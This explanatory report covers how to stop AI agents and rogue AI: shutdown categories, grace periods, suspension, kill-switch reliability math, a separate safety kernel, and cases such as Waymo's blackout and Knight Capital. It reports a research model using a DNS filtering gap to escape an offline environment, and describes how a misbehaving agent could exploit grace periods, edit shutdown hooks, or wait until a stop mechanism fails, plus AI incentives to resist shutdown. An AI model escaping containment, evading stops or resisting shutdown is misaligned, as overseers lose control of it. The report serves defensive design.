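The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Near its peak, the pulse could put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken it tenfold, and many data centres may be similarly protected. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth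 of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer also notes that the attack could hurt people more than the AI, by wrecking the power and communications they would need to fight it.

Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies, at least in principle. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks where to send data. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but the US government would need simultaneous control of companies in many countries.
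- **Addresses.** The domain name system translates website names into IP addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve shut down, stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day. An AI system that had saved the IP addresses would not need the names at all.
- **Cables and exchanges.** More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, some still only planned, make a complete cut infeasible. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

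None of these would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to find and delete the copies while hospitals, banks and emergency services had no internet.

The third option is to send software after the rogue AI. Digital vermin, as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to find computing power wherever it could. But the hunter/killer might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. Building a kill switch into the vermin also poses a dilemma, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

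Vermeer thinks these software tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative. The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread, and that governments should agree on coordinated responses before a crisis. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so it doesn't show that they would fail.

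### Weights that are already public

An AI system can be beyond recall without having escaped, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer who later regrets this can delete the original files and ask hosting sites to remove other copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. But nobody can retrieve the copies on private computers, or even count them. Services can still revoke the credentials they issued to an agent, but the agent's owner can open new accounts.

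The developer has no control over modified versions either. KILLBENCH's agent without safety training ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that a third party had altered and published on Hugging Face. Withdrawing Qwen3.5 would not have affected the altered version. The developer can't force a correction onto copies already released, because the people running them choose whether to install it.

People who have downloaded a model's public weights can run it without the kind of data centre used to train it. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. Chips that need a licence to operate could limit where the model runs, but people could still run it on the ordinary chips they already own.

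## Graceful or immediate shutdown

Once a company knows which part of an AI system to stop, it has to decide how abruptly to stop it. A graceful stop lets the system finish or undo its work in progress and save its state. An immediate stop cuts execution, access or power at once. Designers of factory machines have long faced the same choice and have written rules for it.

### The three stop categories

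IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in computing:

| Category | What happens | On a machine | In computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine coasts to rest | Pulling the plug | Killing a program without notice |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | A drive slows the motor before switching it off | A request to finish, then a forced kill |
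| 2 | The machine brakes under power and the power stays on | A normal pause in production | Freezing a program with its memory intact |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a collection of engineers' answers to a reader's question. Category 2 is unsuitable because the machine still has power after it stops and can restart without anyone taking a further step. A stray signal could start it while someone's hand is inside.

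Category 0 can be less safe than category 1. An engineer in Control Design gives the example of a fast-moving flywheel. Cutting the power could leave the wheel spinning dangerously for a long time, because the motor can no longer brake it. It is better to stop the wheel under power and then cut the power. Some equipment may also need to stay on throughout the stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, mentions magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece magnetically. If an emergency stop released the chuck while the piece was still turning, the piece could fly out of the machine.

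The same standard requires that people be able to press an emergency stop without first considering its effects. The designer considers them in advance and chooses the stop category. Software often leaves that choice to the operator. MuleSoft's kill switch, for example, offers both a soft and a hard stop, so the operator has to decide during an emergency which would do less damage. A company would do better to choose the type of stop for each trigger beforehand and give the operator one button.

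### A request, a grace period and a kill

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many servers, has a standard sequence that resembles a category 1 stop. Raveendran (2024), of the software company Facets.Cloud, describes the steps for ending a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs:

1. Kubernetes runs the "preStop hook", if there is one. This is a command that the developer has attached to the shutdown, perhaps to turn away new requests.
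2. It sends the program a signal called SIGTERM, which asks it to finish. The program can respond by running its own shutdown code, or it can ignore the signal.
3. It waits for a grace period.
4. It sends SIGKILL to anything still running. The operating system enforces this signal, and the program can't refuse it.

Kubernetes's default grace period is 30 seconds, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*, and it includes the time the preStop hook takes to run. A hook that takes 25 seconds therefore leaves the program only five seconds to shut down. If the program exits early, Kubernetes goes to the next step immediately.

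The program doesn't control the time limit, so if it freezes or ignores the request, it can keep running for only 30 more seconds. Without the final kill, SIGTERM would be no more reliable than typing "stop" to an agent. The 30-second default may be too short for agents, since a single file transfer or software test can take longer. Developers can extend the grace period, but that also gives a harmful program more time to run.

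### When to stop at once

Both kinds of stop end the agent. The graceful one takes longer, and the immediate one may damage work in progress. A company should stop the agent at once when:

probability that the alarm is real × harm per minute × extra minutes for a graceful stop > extra damage from an abrupt stop

Suppose an alarm has a 0.2 probability of being real, a graceful stop would take 10 extra minutes, and an abrupt stop would do $5,000 of extra damage. The answer then depends on how fast a misbehaving agent does harm:

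| Harm per minute | Expected harm from waiting | Extra damage from an abrupt stop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Graceful |
| $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Either |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | Immediate |

The company can also calculate how sure it must be that the alarm is real before an immediate stop is the better choice. That threshold is 5% at $10,000 a minute and 50% at $1,000 a minute. Even at $10,000 a minute, a graceful stop would be better if it took less than two and a half extra minutes.

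The rule fits harm that builds up steadily, but an agent that publishes a stolen password does most of its harm in one action. In that case, instead of multiplying the harm per minute by the extra minutes, the company should multiply the chance that the agent acts during the grace period by the cost if it does. With a 50% chance and a cost of $200,000, the expected harm from waiting would be $100,000.

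The $5,000 figure may also be too high, because the unfinished work may not be worth saving if the alarm is real. If an abrupt stop did damage only when the alarm was false, the expected damage would be 80% of $5,000, or $4,000, and the break-even point would fall to $2,000 a minute. However, some interrupted work, such as a half-finished bank transfer, is a problem whether or not the alarm is real.

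### Making an abrupt stop cheaper

Good design can make it easier to choose between a graceful and an immediate shutdown by reducing the damage from an abrupt stop. The simplest measure is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state from which it can resume. A stop then loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half the interval between checkpoints.

Saving takes time too, so more checkpoints aren't always better. If each save takes C seconds and abrupt stops occur every M seconds on average, an agent that saves every T seconds loses about this share of its time:

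C/T + T/(2M)

The agent loses the least time when the interval between checkpoints is T = √(2CM), where C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between abrupt stops. With a five-second save and one abrupt stop a day, the best interval is about 15 minutes, and the agent loses about 1% of its time. The company should keep several old checkpoints, because the latest one may have been saved after the agent went wrong.

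A checkpoint restores the agent's memory but not the world outside it. If an immediate stop hits the invoice agent after it sends a reminder but before it records having done so, the agent will send the reminder again when it restarts. The solution is to make the operation "idempotent", which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The harness could give each reminder a fixed label, such as "invoice 212, second reminder", and the mail service could discard any reminder whose label it had already handled. The agent could then safely resend any reminder it wasn't sure it had sent.

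Some jobs have several steps that must either all finish or not happen at all. For example, an agent might refund a double payment through the bank and then record the refund in the company's accounts. If it is stopped between the two steps, the accounts will be wrong. A single database could undo the first step if the second didn't go through. But the bank and the accounts are separate systems, so the harness needs a compensating action, a prepared step that reverses or completes the half-finished job. The harness should save this step before the job begins, so that an ordinary recovery program can carry it out without the agent. This matters most when the agent was stopped because of a problem with the agent.

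No compensating action can recall a sent email, but the harness can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so that a stop issued in that time can prevent them from being sent.

### Software that can only crash

A program that can survive a crash may not need any other way to stop. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposed building internet services on this principle. Such a program stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery code.

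The argument for crash-only systems starts from the fact that nobody can build a large system that never crashes. Every system therefore needs recovery code, but that code usually runs so rarely that its faults go unnoticed. A crash-only system has no separate shutdown procedure and runs its recovery code at every start. This also leaves less code to maintain and fewer possible states to test.

The usual reason for keeping a graceful shutdown is performance. A system runs faster if it holds changes in memory and writes them to disk later, but it loses any unwritten changes in a crash. Candea and Fox were willing to give up some speed for reliability. They also found, in an informal comparison in which no important data was lost, that restarting cleanly could take longer than restarting after a crash. Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 after a crash, and the Linux system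 Red Hat 8 took 104 and 75.

In this design, the off switch is outside each component and uses none of its code, so a faulty component can't block its own shutdown. The switch might be a forced kill or the power switch of the virtual machine that the component runs on.

Easy recovery also justifies stopping on weaker evidence. Candea and Fox consider it acceptable to crash a component that is only suspected of being faulty, because letting a faulty one run may do more harm than restarting a healthy one. Under the decision rule, if good design cuts the damage from an abrupt stop from $5,000 to $50 and a real fault does $1,000 of damage a minute, an immediate stop is better once the alarm is more than 0.5% likely to be real.

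Their first prototype restarted single components in under a second. When faults occurred, it completed 78% more client requests than a version without these small restarts. But it was designed for services that handle many short requests, most of them repeatable, and an agent's job can last for hours. A harness can address this by treating each call to the model or to a tool as a short request and storing the results elsewhere.

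A harder problem is that the design doesn't handle Byzantine failures, in which a component keeps running but behaves wrongly. A misbehaving agent is much like such a component, and restarting it may only repeat the misbehaviour. Candea and Fox wanted restarts to be automatic, but after a safety trigger the latch has to block them.

### When "off" is not safe

The safe state of a system is the condition in which it does the least harm. For a chatbot this is usually "off", but a robot arm that loses power might drop the engine block it is holding. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that a power or network failure not create a hazard, and specifically that a machine not drop anything it is holding. It also requires emergency stops to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks".

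When an AI system controls a medical device or power stations, stopping it should remove its control over the equipment and leave the equipment running. If an AI system adjusts a patient's insulin pump every few minutes, turning off the pump could endanger the patient, so the stop should end the adjustments and leave the pump delivering a rate that a doctor has set. On a power grid, supply has to match demand continuously. If an AI system that controls power stations stops, the stations can keep their last settings for a short time, but demand soon changes and something else has to take over.

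### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

A driverless car is safe parked at the kerb, but not stopped in the middle of a junction. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

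This worked at first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, which amounts to a graceful stop for a whole fleet.

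Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have mistaken stops for cars.

The smaller numbers are more worrying. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency workers once spent 53 minutes on hold.

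Stopping and requesting remote help is a sensible rule for one car that can't work out how to proceed, but it fails when hundreds of cars do this at once, because they all depend on the same operators. Suppose a remote team can answer 40 requests a minute and a blackout raises demand from 20 a minute to 50. The backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next will wait seven and a half minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car.

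According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure". The timing supports his view, since the signals had been failing since noon and the cars coped until the requests overwhelmed the staff.

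Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so its cars ask for confirmation less often. An AI company could use similar measures for agents that pause to ask a person's permission, because a fault in a shared tool could make thousands of them ask at once.

A system that stops safely may become unsafe later. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A stationary car with power can still move out of an ambulance's way, but one with a dead battery needs a tow. A stopped system that still uses power therefore needs a time limit and a plan for what to do when it is reached.

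The problem goes beyond one power cut. That same month NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, so making cars stop less readily would not be enough. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The cars still ran on local roads. The ban restricted the system to conditions in which it was less dangerous, as the milder states of a shutdown controller do.

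### Falling back to an older model or a person

When people depend on an AI service, its safe state may be a simpler service. The quickest fallback is often an older model, because the harness only has to change which model it calls. But the provider must keep the older model's weights loaded on enough servers, or switching to it could take far longer than stopping the newer one.

Switching to an older model helps only if that model doesn't share the fault. It may be free of a problem caused by the new model's training, but if the agent was following instructions hidden in an email, the older model will read the same email and may follow them too. Until responders know the cause, they should give the older model a fresh context and fewer permissions. For instance, it could draft reminders for a person to send.

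People can also take over, provided there are enough of them. If an AI service answers 10,000 customers a day and one employee can answer 50, fully replacing it would take 200 employees. A company with only 20 could help a tenth of its customers, so it should decide beforehand which requests are urgent and what to tell the other customers. Those employees also need regular practice and a way to see what the AI system was doing when it stopped.

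The EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires something similar for autonomous mobile machines. A remote supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and, where relevant, be able to stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this supervision is active. Applied to AI agents, this rule would mean that an agent that relies on people as its fallback shouldn't run when nobody is on duty.

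### Grace periods for a misbehaving agent

A grace period is meant for cleanup, but a misbehaving agent could use it to do more harm. At the average rate of July's Hugging Face intrusion, an agent could take about 40 more actions in ten minutes. A harness that copied the Kubernetes sequence literally would tell the agent that a shutdown was coming and leave the agent's tools connected while it responded.

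Kubernetes runs whatever command is in a pod's preStop hook, so an agent that could edit its own pod's configuration could add a command to run at shutdown. The operator should prevent the agent from editing that configuration.

An immediate stop avoids these problems but can destroy the evidence in the agent's memory. A graceful stop doesn't reliably protect evidence either, because the agent could delete files before it exits. Records are safest when the harness sends them to another machine as the agent works, since they then survive both kinds of stop.

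Much of the conflict between graceful and immediate shutdown disappears if only the ordinary software gets a grace period. When the stop order arrives, the harness makes no more calls to the model and starts no new tool calls. It lets any operation already under way, such as a bank transfer, finish, then saves the state and exits. This is a good default when an agent has hit a spending cap or made repeated errors. It is unsuitable if the operation under way is itself the suspected harm, or if the agent may have tampered with the harness.

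### Suspending the agent with its state intact

When the evidence is unclear, the company can freeze the agent instead of shutting it down. An operating system can suspend a single program, and the software that runs virtual machines can suspend an entire sandbox. The memory stays intact but no code runs, and the freeze doesn't depend on the agent's own software.

Freezing is also fast. In the earlier example with harm of $10,000 a minute, suspending the agent within two seconds would cut the expected harm from $20,000 to about $67, plus the cost of the delay if the alarm is false. The operator can then release the agent, or copy its memory and terminate it.

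If the agent uses a commercial model, the company can't freeze the provider's servers, but freezing the harness is enough to stop the agent. The harness supplies the model's context for every call, so the model can't take another turn while the harness is frozen. The frozen harness also can't process a reply already in progress.

A suspended agent can start again, so suspension is equivalent to a category 2 stop, which can't serve as an emergency stop under the machinery standard. The EU regulation allows a machine to keep its power during an operational stop only if the control system monitors and maintains the stop. A company that suspends an agent should likewise block its access to tools and revoke its credentials during the suspension, so that it can do little if someone resumes it by mistake.

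An agent suspended halfway through a database update may hold a lock on the records, so other systems cannot change them. The agent's information also goes out of date while it is suspended. If a debtor pays during that time, the invoice agent may still send a reminder when it resumes, so the harness should make it reread the accounts first.

Freezing the software that steers a moving car would be worse than either kind of stop, because a frozen program can't brake. When an AI system controls something physical, the fallback has to take over before anyone suspends the system.

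## How likely the mechanism is to work when needed

Graceful and immediate stops both depend on a mechanism that may fail. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a research question in an offline training environment found a gap in the filtering of domain name (DNS) requests and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models while it checked its fixes. Earlier that month, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was still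 developing an automatic shutdown mechanism.

A failure on demand occurs when a safety mechanism is needed but does not act. The opposite error is a false trip, an unnecessary stop caused by, for example, a few lost heartbeat signals. Refineries and chemical plants measure both. They express failure on demand as a probability, because a broken stop mechanism does no harm until it is needed. False trips cost money whenever they happen, so engineers measure the average time between them.

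### One channel

A channel is a complete path from detecting a problem to stopping the plant, such as a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve. Some faults in a channel are obvious because they shut the plant down. Others stay hidden until a test or an emergency. For example, a valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working valve that is open during normal operation.

Suppose a channel develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year, and engineers test it every T years and repair whatever they find. A fault can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore:

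PFD = λT/2

A channel that develops 0.02 hidden faults a year and is tested yearly has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, or 1 failure in 100 demands. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) adds a smaller term for the time the channel is out of service while engineers repair known faults.

If the same channel were tested more often, at monthly intervals, it would fail on only 1 demand in 1,200. If continuous self-checks caught 90% of the hidden faults and engineers repaired each one within a day, the channel would fail on about 1 demand in 950 even with yearly tests.

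IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Average PFD | Failures on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These bands apply to mechanisms that are needed about once a year or less. For mechanisms needed more often, such as a controller that pauses some agent every day, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

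A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole path, so one weak part can keep the mechanism from meeting it. Scribner reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught only half of a set of simulated attacks. A stop that relied on that monitoring alone would miss at least half of such attacks, far too many for SIL 1, however reliable the rest of the mechanism was.

### A second channel and shared faults

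If either of two channels can stop the system, a stop fails only when both have hidden faults. In the example, each channel has a 2% chance of developing one within a year, so the chance that both do is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Once both have failed, they stay that way for a third of the year on average, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0004 ÷ 3, or about 1 in 7,500. Lundteigen and Rausand use the same one-third average in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* to derive the standard's formulas.

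But some faults hit both channels at once. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and β is the fraction of hidden faults that are of this kind. The formula becomes:

PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If a tenth of faults disable every channel at once, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises to about 1 in 900. The second channel then gets the mechanism only to safety integrity level (SIL) 2, not the SIL 3 calculated without shared faults. Shared faults account for almost nine-tenths of the failures, so a third channel of the same kind would reduce the PFD only to about 1 in 1,000. Testing the original single channel every month would give a lower PFD than using two or three channels.

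Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that makes it affect several channels. Suppose two shutdown controllers fail on the same night because their security certificates expire. The expiry is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both certificates were issued on the same day. Staggering the dates would leave one controller working when the other failed, even if people still forgot to renew the certificates.

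The best protection is to make the channels different. For example, one could end the agent's process while another, run by a different team on different software, revokes its credentials. It is difficult to estimate β, the share of failures that disable the channels together, for a particular industrial plant. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, compares several methods. Nobody has comparable failure records for AI shutdown controllers, so a company should not assume a very low β without evidence.

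### Voting

If either of two channels can stop the system, either can also stop it by mistake. Requiring both to agree prevents most false trips but doubles the chance of a missed stop compared with a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise: the system stops when any two of three channels signal a stop. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about (λT)² + βλT/2, where λ is each channel's rate of dangerous undetected failures, T is the time between tests, and β is the fraction of those failures that share a common cause.

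The table assumes that each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, that staff notice and repair it within a day, and that a tenth of faults of either kind are shared:

| What it takes to stop the system | Missed stops if no faults are shared | Missed stops if a tenth are shared | False trips if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
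| Either of two | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 900 | Once in 5 years |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | Once in 100 years |
| Any two of three | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 700 | Once in 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting fails to stop the system when needed slightly more often than the either-of-two arrangement, but it has a twentieth of the false trips. It also needs a third channel. The figures for false trips depend on staff noticing when one channel disagrees with the others, and GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook excerpt, states this assumption explicitly. If a false signal goes unnoticed for months, a second one from another channel can stop the system.

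A company could let either channel stop an internal test and reserve voting for agents that handle customers' payments.

### Failing closed and failing open

A channel's design partly determines which of the two errors a fault will cause. The single channel in the table has 0.12 faults a year, of which 0.1 stop the system needlessly and 0.02 leave it unable to stop, as is typical of a design that fails closed. If the channel failed open and these two rates were reversed, it would stop the system needlessly only once in 50 years but miss 1 stop in 20.

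Programmers often make software fail open by accident. They write a safety check, then add code that catches any error and lets the program continue so that it won't crash. The check works in every ordinary test, but when the server it depends on goes down, the program continues without it.

If the mechanism fails closed, every controller outage stops all the systems it controls. Repeated outages may tempt engineers to add a temporary bypass, so restarts should be quick.

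### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

A controller also has to be out of the agent's reach. If a safety check runs inside the same program as the agent, an agent that can run code there may be able to replace the check. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe a controller, released in June, that is meant to prevent this. It is a separate program that approves or refuses each consequential action, and it has four main properties:

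- The agent can't change the kernel's code, settings or memory.
- Every consequential action has to pass through the kernel, because the operator leaves no other route open.
- If the kernel doesn't answer, the action fails. If the kernel isn't running, the agent can't start.
- Each approval goes into a log that outsiders can check, signed partly with an operator key that the kernel doesn't hold.

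Dobrin and Chmiel argue that competing products lack the second property. In those products, the agent's own software calls the safety check, so a compromised agent can skip it.

In a test of the kernel, an adversary built to escape attempted 1,000 changes to a copy of a system that rewrites its own components. The kernel allowed 296 harmless changes and refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts. With the kill switch on, it refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones, but blocking changes does not by itself end the program that requests them.

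Dobrin and Chmiel also proved that one function in the kernel's software fails closed. The function decides whether to send a request after the kernel has been unreachable. It has only 12 possible combinations of inputs, so the proof is solid but narrow. They tested the code for signatures, logs and policies but did not prove it correct.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They chose the types of attack themselves and had not yet hired outside attackers. They had not established how the kernel performs under sustained heavy load, or confirmed that the changes it approved took effect. The design also relies on the operator's machines and signing key, so an insider with the key could approve a harmful action. The test is good evidence that separation can work against known attacks on one system, but it can't show how the kernel would fare against a more inventive attacker.

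### Drills on live systems

Tests improve reliability only if they can find the faults that would stop the mechanism from working. Suppose a company tests its controller every day, but the test only checks that the controller replies and never stops a real job. If the test misses a tenth of hidden faults, and these missed faults arise at a rate of 0.002 a year, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) over five years of service would be about 1 in 200, despite more than 1,800 successful tests.

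Some drills have to stop real work. Stopping a refinery for a drill is expensive, but an AI company can stop a low-stakes job without warning and use network records to check when its activity ended. Some drills should happen at night, when the person on duty has to wake up and find the right command.

Dobrin and Chmiel's project shows the value of testing a live system. They rewrote the kernel in a new programming language and, before each update, compared a sample of its decisions with the old version's. After deployment, they ran the full set of comparisons every day against the live software. The first run found nine differences that the sampled test had missed.

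The same outside check should follow every real stop. In the September incident, it could have shown within about a minute that the run was still going.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had no working way to stop its own software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code in late July on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once turned it on.

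When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting activated the old function. The function no longer counted completed trades, so it kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into about 4 million trades.

Knight's systems began emailing staff about the fault at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. They sent 97 emails, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. An automatic cutoff at that limit would have acted almost at once, because the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

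Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. Disconnecting all eight servers would have required no diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no guidance on when to disconnect it.

### Kill functions in trading rules

The US Market Access Rule, which already applied to Knight, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule emphasizes automatic limits over a button that somebody has to press. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the case against Knight was the SEC's first enforcement action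 under the rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million.

European Union rules in force since January 2018 explicitly require investment firms to have a kill function. According to Better Regulation's *Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. The UK has kept the same wording in *Resilience of Trading Systems*. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires UK firms to decide how they will develop and test a trading algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it.

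Cancelling unexecuted orders wouldn't have been enough at Knight Capital. Cancellation can't reverse completed trades, and the faulty servers would have kept sending new orders unless someone also blocked them.

Trading venues must have a kill function too. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension ordered by the venue or a regulator. A fault in the member's own software is unlikely to disable this second way of cancelling orders, because it runs on the venue's computers. AI companies could make similar arrangements with the services their agents use. For example, a mail provider could agree to delete an agent's queued messages if the company lost control of the agent.

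### When faults are not random

The reliability formulas assume that hidden faults appear at random, as they do when a valve rusts. Software doesn't wear out. A mistake in its design is there from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. Having eight servers gave Knight no protection, because once they ran the same code they all failed in the same way. For a fault of this kind, β is close to 1 and a second copy adds almost no protection. IEC 61508 therefore requires stricter development and testing methods at higher safety levels instead of assigning a failure rate to software mistakes.

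The formulas also assume that the emergency doesn't break the mechanism. At Knight, the program that displayed the firm's positions fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports were wrong just when staff needed them. A monitor for AI agents could also fall behind if thousands of agents misbehaved at once.

The mechanism is less likely to work against an adversary, which can choose when to act. The 1 in 100 figure is an average over the year, and the chance of a hidden fault is twice as high just before the annual test. An agent that could tell when the mechanism was broken might wait for it to break. The single channel in the example has about an 18% chance of breaking at some point over ten years, and an agent that acted only then would always succeed.

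An adversary could also break the mechanism itself. Scribner reports that the AI testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has patched some of them. It is encouraging that testers found the weaknesses first, but three weeks of work gives little idea of how many remain.

The calculations are still useful for crashed servers, broken connections and other random faults. They give a best case, because a stop can't be more reliable than the equipment it runs on. If that best case is poor, it is reason enough to reject the design, even without considering clever adversaries. A proof can support a stronger claim about a small piece of code, provided its assumptions hold. Leases also help, because they limit how long an agent can act through a working gate even if every stop command fails.

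### What drills and stopping times can establish

Drills can provide evidence about the whole mechanism, including its software and operators. If a mechanism passes n drills without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 drills without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. At ten drills a day, 3,000 drills would take about ten months.

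This holds only if the drills resemble real emergency stops. By the same rule, the kernel's 704 refusals would put its failure rate below about 1 in 230, but the refused attempts were not a random sample of what an attacker might try. Evidence from earlier drills is also weaker after a major software update, or if the agent can recognise a drill.

OpenAI's published stopping times are limited evidence of how well a shutdown would work when needed. The 35-second limit for Control Room is OpenAI's figure for its own system, and it excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide how to respond. In the September incident, which was a real emergency, people knew of the problem within about 18 minutes but took hours to end the run. OpenAI announced Control Room after that incident, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison of the same mechanism.

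If a report gives only the average time for successful stops, a mechanism that failed in one of every ten drills could still look fast. A more informative report would also give the number of drills, the number of failures and the slowest stop. It should measure each stop from the agent's first forbidden action until an outside check confirms that the activity has ended.

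## Whether AI systems accept being shut down

A stop can also fail because the AI system has a reason to keep running. A system can't achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off, so staying on helps with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The system would not need a survival instinct to have this reason.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for learning agents, describes the incentive to prevent or seek shutdown in terms of reward. If an agent receives no reward after shutdown, one that expects to earn 5 more points by continuing has a reason to prevent it, and one that expects to lose 5 has a reason to switch itself off. Only an agent whose expected future reward is exactly zero has no reason to do either.

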